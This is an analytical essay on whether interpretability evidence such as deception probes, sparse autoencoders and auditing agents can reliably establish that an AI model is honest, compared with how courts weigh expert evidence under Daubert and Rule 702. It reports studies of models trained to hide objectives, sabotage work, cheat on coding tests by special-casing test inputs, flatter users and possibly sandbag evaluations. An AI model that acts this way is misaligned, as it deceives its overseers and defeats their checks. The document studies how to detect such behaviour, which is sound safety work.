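A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters for *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), in which a language model and a panel of three psychologists each judged whether 723 candidate features were valid. The model accepted 286, the psychologists accepted 138, and both accepted 103. The paper notes that the model accepted about 75 percent of the features the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 183 of the model's 286, or 64 percent.

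The two agreed on 505 features in all, counting the 402 that both rejected. That is 69.8 percent, but given how many features each rejected, they would have agreed on 56.5 percent by chance. Kappa is therefore

(0.698 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.31

which is weak. The paper sensibly concludes that human oversight is still essential, and its final procedure has a psychologist check the model's labels.

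Agreement is higher when the question is easier. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted features into five broad types, such as semantic and syntactic, and two graduate students checked a sample. Kappa was 0.81 overall but 0.58 for the category of other or uninterpretable features. The students also reclassified 11 percent of the features GPT-4 had called semantic. Deciding that a feature concerns meaning rather than grammar is presumably much easier than deciding that it represents an intention to mislead.

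*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also found a close match between a language model and a fixed rule for identifying semantic features. The test used only features that clearly passed or failed the rule, with no borderline cases. Both methods also used the same few words for each feature, so they would make the same mistake if those words were misleading. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, much as automatic scoring gave high scores to SAEs trained on random networks.

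### Looking for a planted flaw

An auditing game tests a whole investigation instead of a single label. One team trains a model to have a flaw, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective related to reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent.

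People can't replay the game once they know the answer, and recruiting enough experts for a large study is hard. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that could play repeatedly. It found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions, and when it failed, it had often fixated on an early theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

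The agent needed both interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data to succeed. According to Anthropic, the interpretability tools worked by helping the agent trace strange behaviour to the training data that caused it. An outside auditor may not have that data, and a real flaw may not come from any particular examples. Anthropic therefore repeated the game without giving the agent the training data. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and the agent had to find the one motive behind them. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

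That is a large improvement, but when an auditor misses the motive at least 85 percent of the time, finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model doesn't have one. If the chance that a model has such a motive is 50 percent, and the auditor never reports a motive that isn't there, finding nothing lowers that chance only to about 46 percent.

AuditBench is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them was right. These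 are some of its success rates across all the models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent questions the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The helper writes many openings, and the model continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | The model writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
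| Prefilling with a helper model | The model has to continue a reply that the helper has started | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | The agent reads conversations that Petri considered most suspicious | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A change to the activations is meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. On the models that were easiest to audit, five interpretability tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models trained not to confess by the stronger method, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. Honesty steering did particularly badly, partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads.

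SAEs did help in some cases. In one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, because it got ideas for what to ask from features about government and regulation. With other tools, it found the bias in 14 or 15 attempts.

In another case, the agent failed to follow up on a useful clue from the SAE. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have found the cheating with the same tool. A success rate therefore describes a tool as used by a particular analyst, and a developer can't cite it for a different analyst.

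### Testing the analyst

A proficiency test can measure how often an interpretability analyst is right, even without a theory of how the analyst reaches a judgment. The organisers give the analyst models that they already know to be flawed or sound and count the mistakes, much as one might test a perfume tester with unmarked bottles. A written protocol can make analysts consistent, but measuring their accuracy requires known answers.

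Such a test must include models without a planted flaw. AuditBench included none, and its agent could make ten guesses, so its success rates don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none. For example, an analyst who guessed flattery every time would be right about every model trained to flatter.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues came closer to a proper proficiency test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested all five. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours in total to review the results and judge each model without knowing which was which. He got all five right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the saboteurs and below 50 percent for the benign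 models.

Bowman's skill mattered. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence about the other two was lost among thousands of transcripts. He found it by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. But he read what the models had written and done, not their activations, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The test was also very small. Bowman judged all five models correctly, but someone guessing by coin toss would do the same one time in 32. With no errors on three saboteurs and two benign models, his true miss rate could still be 63 percent and his rate of false accusations 78 percent.

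If he examined 30 flawed and 30 benign models without an error, both upper limits would fall to about 10 percent. At the same pace, the 60 models would take him 24 hours, or about three working days, not counting the work of training them. That seems feasible for a large developer, which could train the models once and use them to test several analysts separately.

Smaller tests could check the skills described earlier. To test feature naming, the organisers could mix real features with decoys made from random passages and count how often the analyst confidently labels a decoy. For attribution graphs, she could predict in writing how suppressing a given group of features will affect the output, before anyone runs the intervention. Neither test requires her to explain how she reached her answer.

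### Flaws that nobody planted

An analyst may become very good at finding planted flaws and still miss those that develop by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that flaws planted through short, narrow training may leave clearer traces than flaws that emerge gradually. Their results suggest that this worry is serious, because even among planted flaws, success depended heavily on the planting method. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

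Auditors have also found behaviours nobody planted. An automated tester that found seven of ten planted behaviours also detected a "spiritual bliss" state that Claude 4's conversations could drift into. Natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. These successes show that at least some of the skill of finding planted behaviours carries over to unplanted ones. They can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the auditors overlooked.

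A planted-flaw test is therefore more useful for disqualifying an analyst than for certifying her. If she misses models that sabotage openly, there is little reason to trust her to catch subtler ones, but a perfect score doesn't show that she would catch them.

Two independent teams could roughly estimate how many unplanted flaws remain by auditing the same model and comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 20 genuine flaws, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team has then found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are about 15 / 0.25 = 60 in total, of which the teams have found 30. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious flaws and miss the hidden ones.

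## Should unreliable evidence be excluded or only given less weight?

A judge who doubts an expert's opinion can rule it inadmissible, so the jury never hears it, or admit it and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

In Daubert, the Supreme Court left many weaknesses in expert evidence for the jury to weigh. It wrote that cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions are the usual ways to challenge evidence that is "shaky but admissible". The opposing lawyer can ask the expert about her failures and call another expert who disagrees. But this applies only to evidence that has already passed the reliability test, which the judge must still apply.

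### Why Rule 702 changed in 2023

In 1987, the Supreme Court held that the proponent must prove that the facts on which admissibility depends are more likely true than not. Rule 702 didn't mention this standard. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the December 2023 amendment added it to the rule's text because many courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight. Furman chairs the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules.

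Suppose a developer's expert has validated a lie probe only on role-play, and offers its score on an answer that nobody prompted. Under the amended rule, the judge has to decide whether it is more likely than not that the expert reliably applied a reliable method to this kind of answer, rather than leave that question to cross-examination. If she is satisfied, the remaining doubts go to the jury. The committee's note to the amendment gives the example of an expert who has a sufficient basis for her opinion but has not read every study.

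In May 2026 the committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on adding the same standard to Rule 104(a), which covers admissibility decisions in general.

### Machine evidence that nobody can cross-examine

Cross-examination doesn't help if the witness knows nothing about how the evidence was produced. Furman gives the example of a facial recognition match offered by someone who merely "pressed the button". Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reports a more extreme example from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

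Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to Rule 702's requirements. The version published in 2025 exempted simple instruments such as thermometers. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review. The committee then received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

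Critics objected to the rule for different reasons. The Justice Department argued in a letter that existing rules were enough, and predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", as Law360 reported. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that judges would apply the stricter test to surveillance footage and location data. Other commenters thought that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A similar worry was that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that "the status quo already allows this".

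At its May 2026 meeting, the committee favoured a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated". The proponent would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert, but in exceptional circumstances could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note suggests asking whether anyone has validated the system under conditions similar to those in the case, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its results, the court should usually find that the proponent has not shown that the system is reliable. The proponent can overcome that finding by showing how the system was trained and proving that its error rate is low. A deception probe that predicts well for unknown reasons would need the same kind of evidence.

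The draft note also concedes that the opponent may find it harder to challenge the weight of machine output than that of human testimony, and it suggests warning jurors that a result isn't reliable just because a machine produced it.

The committee held off publishing the redraft so that technology experts could examine it first. The Standing Committee took no action on the rule in June, as the drafters had recommended. The experts met the committee on 15 October, and Baker Botts said afterwards that the committee appeared split. Bellin's abstract already lists the rule among proposals that did not survive public comment. In early November, Law360 described the wider project as close to being shelved. At that point the rule had not been adopted, and no formal decision to abandon it had been reported.

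### Schauer's case for admitting imperfect lie detection

*Schauer on (fMRI) Lie Detection in the Law (Part Two)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) sets out the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's argument that courts had been too strict with fMRI lie detection because they borrowed their standards from science. In his view, the value of evidence in court depends on how far it shifts the probability of a disputed fact, on the standard of proof, and on which side offers it. A test that is right 70 percent of the time can't prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but it could help a defendant, who only has to raise a doubt.

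The blog gives the example of an alibi that a scan makes 70 percent likely to be true, but it leaves "Bayesian considerations to one side". Those considerations matter too much to leave out, as Laken's six percent figure showed. Suppose the test flags 70 percent of liars and passes 70 percent of honest people. An honest person is then about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as likely to pass as a liar. If the other evidence puts the chance of guilt at 96 percent (odds of 24 to 1), and the defendant is lying only if he is guilty, a pass lowers that chance to about 91 percent. The blog uses 95 percent as a rough figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the scan should lead to an acquittal. But if the other evidence puts the chance of guilt at 99 percent, a pass lowers it only to about 98 percent, which is still enough to convict. Schauer's point therefore holds, but it helps only defendants whose cases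 are already close.

He also argued that courts should compare lie detection with the oath and cross-examination they already use. Nobody knows the error rate of either, and a practised liar may get past both, so even a mediocre test might improve on them.

The most serious objection, which Semrau also faced, is that the accuracy figures came from laboratories. Schauer answered that eyewitness research also relies heavily on students, and its results have generally held up with more varied people and more realistic conditions. He accepted that the pressure of a trial is hard to reproduce, but pointed to a 2009 study by Greene and Paxton in which volunteers could win money by lying about whether they had predicted coin flips, and the results fitted the theory behind the scans. That is some evidence, but the success of eyewitness research doesn't show whether brain scans will do equally well,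 and Ganis's finger-movement experiment gives a specific reason to doubt that they will.

Schauer rightly rejected another objection, that a figure for a whole group provides no information about one defendant. If a test is right about seven people in ten, that is useful information about someone drawn from the same group.

His comparison with cross-examination is incomplete, though, because the jury would see the scan in addition to hearing the cross-examination. A court needs to know whether jurors reach better verdicts with both than with cross-examination alone. They might reach worse ones if they trust the scan more than it deserves.

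### Weighing everything in a release decision

Exclusion mainly protects jurors, who hear the evidence once and can't run their own tests. A board deciding whether to release an AI model can ask for the raw scores, hire a critic or wait for another experiment. The board has also probably seen the evidence by the time it decides whether to exclude it. For much the same reason, federal judges often apply Rule 702 less strictly when they try a case without a jury. So perhaps the board should consider all the results and give less weight to the unreliable ones.

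The standard way to do this uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a result occurs when the answer is a lie with how often it occurs when the answer is honest. For an answer that the probe flags, the ratio is

TPR / FPR

and for an answer that it passes, the ratio is

(1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

The board multiplies the odds it gave before seeing the result by this ratio. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent chance that a disputed answer is a lie, or odds of 1 to 9. A poor probe flags 40 percent of lies and 20 percent of honest answers, so a flag has a ratio of 2. The odds become 2 to 9, and the chance rises to 18 percent. The same calculation for four invented probes gives:

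| Probe | TPR | FPR | Chance of a lie after a flag | Chance of a lie after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| Poor | 40% | 20% | 18% | 7.7% |
| Useless | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Backwards | 10% | 20% | 5% | 11% |

The useless probe does no harm because its ratio is 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The backwards probe is slightly informative if the board knows it is backwards. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who updates correctly can expect to decide at least as well with free evidence as without it. So if the board knew all the ratios, it would not need a gatekeeper to exclude unreliable evidence.

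### When the ratio is unknown

The board usually won't know them. Suppose a developer has tested a probe on thousands of honest answers and measured a false positive rate of 1 percent, but nobody knows how many unprompted lies the probe catches. If it catches 95 percent, a pass has a ratio of 0.05 and is strong evidence of honesty. If it catches 5 percent, the ratio is 0.96 and a pass is almost no evidence of honesty.

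A Bayesian can still estimate how much a pass should count. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, her average TPR is 50 percent and a pass roughly halves the odds of a lie. But that estimate rests on her opinion of the probe, not on a measurement of it. If the developer supplies the opinion, the board is taking the developer's word for it, which *Joiner* allowed judges to refuse to do.

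The guess does more damage when the board uses it repeatedly. Say the model gave ten answers on a topic, which are either all lies or all honest, and the probe passed all ten. Treating each pass as a fresh halving of the odds gives a combined ratio of about 1/900. But if the probe misses 95 percent of lies of this kind, it will probably pass most of them, and often all ten. The correct ratio is

(0.5 × 0.05¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰) / 0.99¹⁰ = 0.33

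so ten passes only cut the odds to a third. Starting from a 10 percent chance of a lie, the board should end up at 3.5 percent, or about 1 in 28. The careless calculation gives about 1 in 8,000.

Using several instruments may not solve this, since a probe, an SAE and an activation verbalizer that read the same layer could all miss a lie that leaves no trace there.

These are good reasons for a threshold. A board that refuses to count a probe until someone has measured its errors on the relevant kind of lie will lose some useful information, but it avoids basing a confident conclusion on a guess. The case for a threshold is weaker when the error rates are known but bad, since the board can then use the ratio and give the result little weight.

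### Do impressive images persuade too much?

Another common argument for exclusion is that people can't give a technical-looking result the low weight it deserves. Early research on brain scans supported this. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that readers rated the reasoning in short neuroscience articles more highly when the text came with a brain image. Later studies mostly failed to find this effect. In 2013 Michael and colleagues repeated the study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined their results with the original results, and found that the image had little or no influence.

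The type of test may influence jurors more than a brain image does. In a 2011 experiment by McCabe, Castel and Rhodes, mock jurors returned more guilty verdicts after reading about fMRI lie detection evidence than after reading about a polygraph or no lie detection. When lawyers challenged the scan's validity in cross-examination, guilty verdicts fell to the level without any lie detection evidence.

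That result supports Daubert's reliance on cross-examination, as long as someone is there to do it. A release decision may not involve an opposing expert, and a board could then easily overrate a probe. Appointing a critic would be the more direct remedy, though. Also, none of these experiments tested attribution graphs or people who assess AI models for a living.

### Why the factors should not be added up

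As a compromise, a gatekeeper might score a method on each Daubert factor and admit it if the total is high enough. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, the July 2026 audit of text watermarks, used a similar approach. It scored three methods from 0 to 5 on each of 12 criteria taken from the Daubert factors and a NIST guide to digital forensics. To pass conditionally, a method needed 40 of 60 points and had to clear three mandatory gates, one of which required documented error rates.

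The audit then tested how well the methods detected their own marks, first in untouched texts and then after a small language model had reworded them:

| Method | Score | Own marked texts missed | Unmarked controls wrongly flagged | Detections lost after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 37 | 21 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 40 | 25 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text (open-source version) | 35 | 24 of 30 | 10 of 184 | 58 of 59 |

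Unigram passed with exactly 40 points and cleared every gate, although it missed the largest share of its own texts and lost every detection after rewording. Four of the 12 criteria covered practical matters such as documentation and efficiency, so a method could earn up to a third of the points without detecting anything. The error-rate gate didn't stop Unigram because it only required documented error rates, however high they were.

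Counting how many of the five factors each method satisfied would have been no better. All three methods passed on testability and peer review, failed on error rate and standards, and got partial credit for general acceptance. The method that wrongly flagged 5.4 percent of the controls would therefore have scored the same as the two that flagged none.

The audit calls Unigram "forensically useless", which is slightly too harsh. Unigram caught 17 percent of untouched marked texts and raised no false alarms in 237 controls, so its true FPR is probably below 1.6 percent if those controls were independent. On these estimates, a detection is at least ten times as likely in a marked text as in an unmarked one. The likelihood ratios therefore show a difference that is not visible in the total of 40: Unigram can give some support to a claim that a mark is present, but hardly any to a claim that it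 is absent. These figures are rough because the test used only 30 marked texts of 50 tokens each, and a forger might also have planted the mark.

Adding up marks for the five Daubert factors doesn't work because the factors serve different purposes. Peer review and operating standards help a gatekeeper decide whether to believe a reported error rate, but they can't make up for a bad one. If each factor is marked out of five, a deception probe with zero for error rate and full marks on the rest would score 20 out of 25, even though it might miss every lie.

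### Does reassurance need stronger evidence than alarm?

Schauer set a lower bar for the defendant's evidence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. With a dangerous AI model, the worse mistake is usually to release it when it is deceptive, which suggests setting a lower bar for evidence that the model is deceptive than for evidence that it isn't.

Suppose releasing a deceptive model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying an honest one. The board should release only if the chance of deception is below about 1 percent. If it currently puts the chance at 0.8 percent, a flag from the poor probe in the earlier table doubles the odds and justifies a delay. If it starts at 10 percent, a pass justifies release only if it cuts the odds to about an eleventh of what they were, which requires a probe that catches more than 91 percent of lies. To show with 95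 percent confidence that a probe meets that standard, the developer would need to test it on about 33 independent lies of the relevant kind, and the probe would have to catch them all.

Uncertainty about the TPR also affects a flag and a pass differently. For the probe with an FPR of 1 percent and a TPR that could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent, a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by at least 5, while a pass may barely change them. Researchers can measure the FPR on honest answers, which are plentiful, but they need verified lies to measure the TPR. A flag can therefore deserve attention before a pass from the same probe does. This would not hold for a probe that often flags honest answers, or whose FPR has risen since its developer last measured it.

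A low bar for alarms can cause delays, which also do harm, and a developer that must stop for every flag has a reason not to install the probe. The board can limit both problems by treating a weak alarm as grounds for further investigation and requiring much stronger evidence to cancel the release.

A developer should not dismiss a probe's flags as unreliable while citing its passes as proof of honesty. Laken did something similar when he discounted the scan Semrau failed and relied on the scans Semrau passed. The developer could defend that choice only by measuring how often the probe flags honest answers and how often it misses lies, and showing that it catches nearly every lie.

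## Is the reliability test applied evenly to all sides?

A developer who discounts a probe's flags but relies on its passes applies two standards to one method. Legal scholars have long complained that judges do something similar with Daubert, enforcing it strictly against people who sue companies and leniently against prosecutors. If they are right, the leniency is misplaced, because the law treats a wrongful conviction as a worse mistake than a wrong civil judgment and therefore requires stronger proof in criminal cases.

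### Counting the challenges

Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, went through the American court opinions that cited Daubert between July 1993 and August 1999, nearly 1,600 in all. He read the criminal cases himself and had an assistant read about half of the civil ones. The table shows how often a challenge to an expert succeeded:

| Courts | Against prosecution experts | Against defence experts in criminal cases | Against civil plaintiffs' experts |
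|---|---|---|---|
| Federal appeal courts | 6 of 67 (9%) | 44 of 54 (81%) | Nearly two-thirds |
| Federal trial courts | 1 of 12, and only in part | 28 of 42 (67%) | Nearly two-thirds |
| State courts | 50 of 211 (24%) | About three-quarters of 70 | 40% |

Even the few successful challenges to prosecution experts often changed little. Of the six successful federal appeals, only one, about a portable breath test, led to a new trial because the evidence itself was unreliable.

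The appeal figures probably exaggerate the gap. If a judge excludes a prosecution expert and the jury acquits, the prosecution can't appeal, so the case isn't counted. The trial court figures avoid this problem, but they include only 12 challenges to prosecution experts. None led to complete exclusion, but the true rate could still be 22 percent.

Prosecutors and civil plaintiffs also call different kinds of experts. Risinger accepted that prosecutors might offer better evidence, and that criminal defendants might routinely object even to sound evidence. The gap was much smaller in state courts, partly because those courts heard more disputes about DNA, roadside eye tests for drunkenness and psychological testimony about victims, and prosecutors lost a fair number of them.

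### The same kind of expert in both courts

Seaman (2013), in *A Tale of Two Dauberts*, reduced this problem by looking at two kinds of expert who testify in both civil and criminal trials. Federal judges completely excluded handwriting examiners in 5 of 45 criminal opinions but in 7 of 11 civil ones. The prosecution had called the examiner in all but one of the criminal cases. If judges excluded examiners equally often in both kinds of case, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. That calculation treats the opinions as independent, which probably overstates the evidence, since judges cite one another.

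The experts' qualifications may explain part of the difference. One civil judge rejected an examiner as unqualified, and the private examiners whom civil litigants hire may generally have less training than those who work for the police.

Judges admitted fire investigators' testimony in about 75 percent of both criminal and civil cases, although Seaman found only eight criminal rulings, compared with 135 civil ones. She suggests that fire investigation is easier to test because researchers can burn a room and see which marks an accidental fire leaves. Some supposed signs of arson turned out not to indicate arson, and the field has slowly changed its methods. Handwriting examiners have been much more reluctant to take part in tests. Seaman also cites work by Joseph Sanders on drunk-driving cases, where judges excluded prosecution evidence when they could tell good tests from bad ones.

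The evidence therefore best supports a narrower complaint than the usual one. Judges seem especially lenient towards long-established forensic methods that nobody has tested well, and prosecutors are the main users of them.

*The Myth of the Reliability Test* (Garrett and Fabricant, 2018) found this leniency in 229 criminal cases from states that had copied the reliability wording added to Rule 702 in 2000. Judges rarely discussed error rates. They usually admitted the evidence because earlier courts had done so, because the expert had good credentials, or because the field supposedly accepted the method. Courts upheld the exclusion of a defence expert in 34 cases and found that a prosecution expert should have been excluded in 16. These counts don't account for how many experts each side challenged, so they aren't success rates.

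Two rulings from 2015 show how differently judges can treat the same method. In a civil suit by a man wrongly convicted partly on bite-mark evidence, a federal judge cited an error rate of 63 percent and doubted that such evidence could satisfy Rule 702. Four months later, a Florida judge admitted bite-mark evidence in a criminal case under a rule with the same wording. The judge considered the error rate irrelevant, partly because the method depends on experience and training.

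Scientific bodies have repeatedly criticised this kind of evidence. In 2009 the National Research Council reported that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link forensic evidence to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. It also noted that judges were doing little to keep unreliable testimony out. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) concluded that bite-mark, shoeprint and firearms comparisons lacked basic scientific validity. Seaman found that the 2009 report had not changed how courts treated handwriting evidence.

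### Why prosecutors might win more often

Money is one likely reason, because a company facing a large claim can hire its own scientists and fight hard over admissibility, which few criminal defendants can afford. In the six years after Daubert, federal trial courts published 34 times as many civil opinions on expert reliability as in the six years before, but only about five times as many criminal ones. In a passage that Seaman quotes, Risinger thinks that if a huge claim against General Motors or Microsoft had depended on bite marks, the lawyers would have examined the method much more thoroughly, and often with a different result.

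Prosecutors also use the same methods in case after case, so they have reason to defend a method beyond the trial at hand. In United States v. Llera Plaza, a federal judge in Pennsylvania found that fingerprint comparison did not meet Daubert's criteria on testing, peer review and standards. The judge thought that excluding it completely would go too far after a century of acceptance, and barred only the expert's final opinion on whose print it was. Prosecutors replied that this would damage both this case and others, and the judge then allowed the opinion too.

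Courts can come to treat a method's past admission as a substitute for evidence that it is reliable. A judge quoted in *Up to the Courts* recalls asking a forensic expert about his error rate. The expert said it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". But the jurors had heard his testimony, so their verdicts couldn't confirm it. Precedent has a similar weakness. If one court admits a method without examining it and fifty others cite that decision, the method gains a long record in court without anyone having checked it.

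Appeals do little to correct this. An appeal court overturns a ruling on an expert only if the trial judge abused her discretion. According to the National Academies, the appeal court in *Joiner* had reviewed exclusions more strictly than admissions, and the Supreme Court rejected that approach. The standard now protects whichever side won at trial, which in criminal cases is usually the prosecution. Even if the judge made a mistake, the conviction stands if the mistake was "harmless", meaning it probably didn't affect the verdict. That happened in three of the six successful federal appeals that Risinger counted.

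These explanations are all plausible, but none of the studies separates their effects.

When Seaman wrote, Georgia's evidence code applied Daubert in civil cases but provided that expert opinions in criminal cases "shall always be admissible", although the state's courts still required some showing that a new scientific technique worked. Georgia extended Daubert to criminal cases in July 2022. Seaman had tentatively preferred two openly different standards to a single one that judges apply unevenly, because the word "Daubert" suggests that someone has tested the evidence scientifically. The word "validated" could mislead readers of a safety report in the same way.

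### When one company holds all the evidence

A prosecutor with weak evidence still has to persuade a judge to admit it, but an AI developer often trains the probe, controls access to the model and decides whether the results are good enough for release. The explanations for prosecutors' success also apply to developers. A developer has far more staff and computing power than its critics, will want to use the same probe on its next model, and can point out that it already relied on the probe for the last one. Outsiders who can't rerun the experiment have to defer to the developer or ignore the result.

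Scrutiny can become uneven without anyone being dishonest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has 50 alarming findings and 50 reassuring ones, and that ten of each are wrong. Alarming findings threaten the release date, so the team checks them carefully and discovers eight of the ten mistakes. It checks the reassuring ones less carefully and discovers only two:

| | Findings left | Still wrong | Share wrong |
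|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Reassuring | 48 | 8 | 17% |

The team was right to reject every finding that it rejected. But the remaining evidence makes the model look safer than it is.

A limited search found no documented case in which a developer accepted a reassuring interpretability finding and dismissed an alarming one of similar quality. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because findings dismissed internally would rarely become public. There is also some evidence of a developer accepting an alarming finding. Anthropic published the finding that suppressing test awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave, and acknowledged that its probe for test awareness was noisy.

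A developer could check whether it scrutinizes alarming and reassuring findings equally by logging every finding before anyone reviews it, then counting how many extra checks each kind received. It could also give some reviewers a finding with the conclusion reversed and see whether they raise the same objections to the method.

### Who could act as gatekeeper?

Several arrangements from 2026 could bring in outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could watch staff choose a probe's layer and threshold, and could see failed runs that never reach a system card. Their presence doesn't in itself entitle them to run their own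 interventions on the model, publish a bad result or stop a release. Those rights would depend on the terms of the arrangement.

The Associated Press reported that the White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor of internal controls could check that a company followed its own procedure for testing a probe, but judging whether the procedure was sound would require access to the test data and probably to the model. Similarly, an audit required by state legislation such as Illinois SB 315 would do little to test claims about a model's internals unless the auditor could also examine the model.

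*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of how much outsiders can do with published documents. Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

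The reviewers found serious gaps just by reading DeepMind's safety case. It didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees. It also assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. Against this assumption, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. The failure shows that a single change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts, but because it was an accident, it doesn't show that a saboteur would escape detection.

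The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show the dangerous abilities on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. A model that deliberately underperformed could have produced the same results, and DeepMind had not ruled this out. The reviewers could identify this weakness from the documents, but they had no means of looking inside Gemini to check whether it had deliberately underperformed.

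The reviewers applied a demanding standard. They judged the safety case as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for that or only as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. DeepMind received this scrutiny because it had published its argument in unusual detail, and a developer that publishes nothing avoids such scrutiny. The reviewers worried that their criticism might discourage other companies from publishing, so they tried to keep it constructive.

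Companies that build products on these models have a similar problem. Barrett and colleagues note in their later work on understanding that these companies would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but that developers don't currently supply one.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends controlled disclosure for evidence that has to stay confidential. The developer would state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers examine it, with more access for more critical decisions. For a deception probe, this could mean letting reviewers see the unpublished runs and try their own lies on the model. The paper also recommends that reviewers assess the risks and the weight of the evidence themselves before reading the developer's assessment, so that it doesn't influence their conclusions.

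Access would still not make them gatekeepers. The DeepMind reviewers noticed early that important material was missing, such as a full analysis of how the model might cause harm. They wrote that if they had been in closer contact with the company, they could have rejected the case at that point and asked for the missing material. Instead they spent part of their four person-months doing the missing analysis themselves. A judge who finds such a gap can exclude the evidence and leave the proponent to fill the gap.
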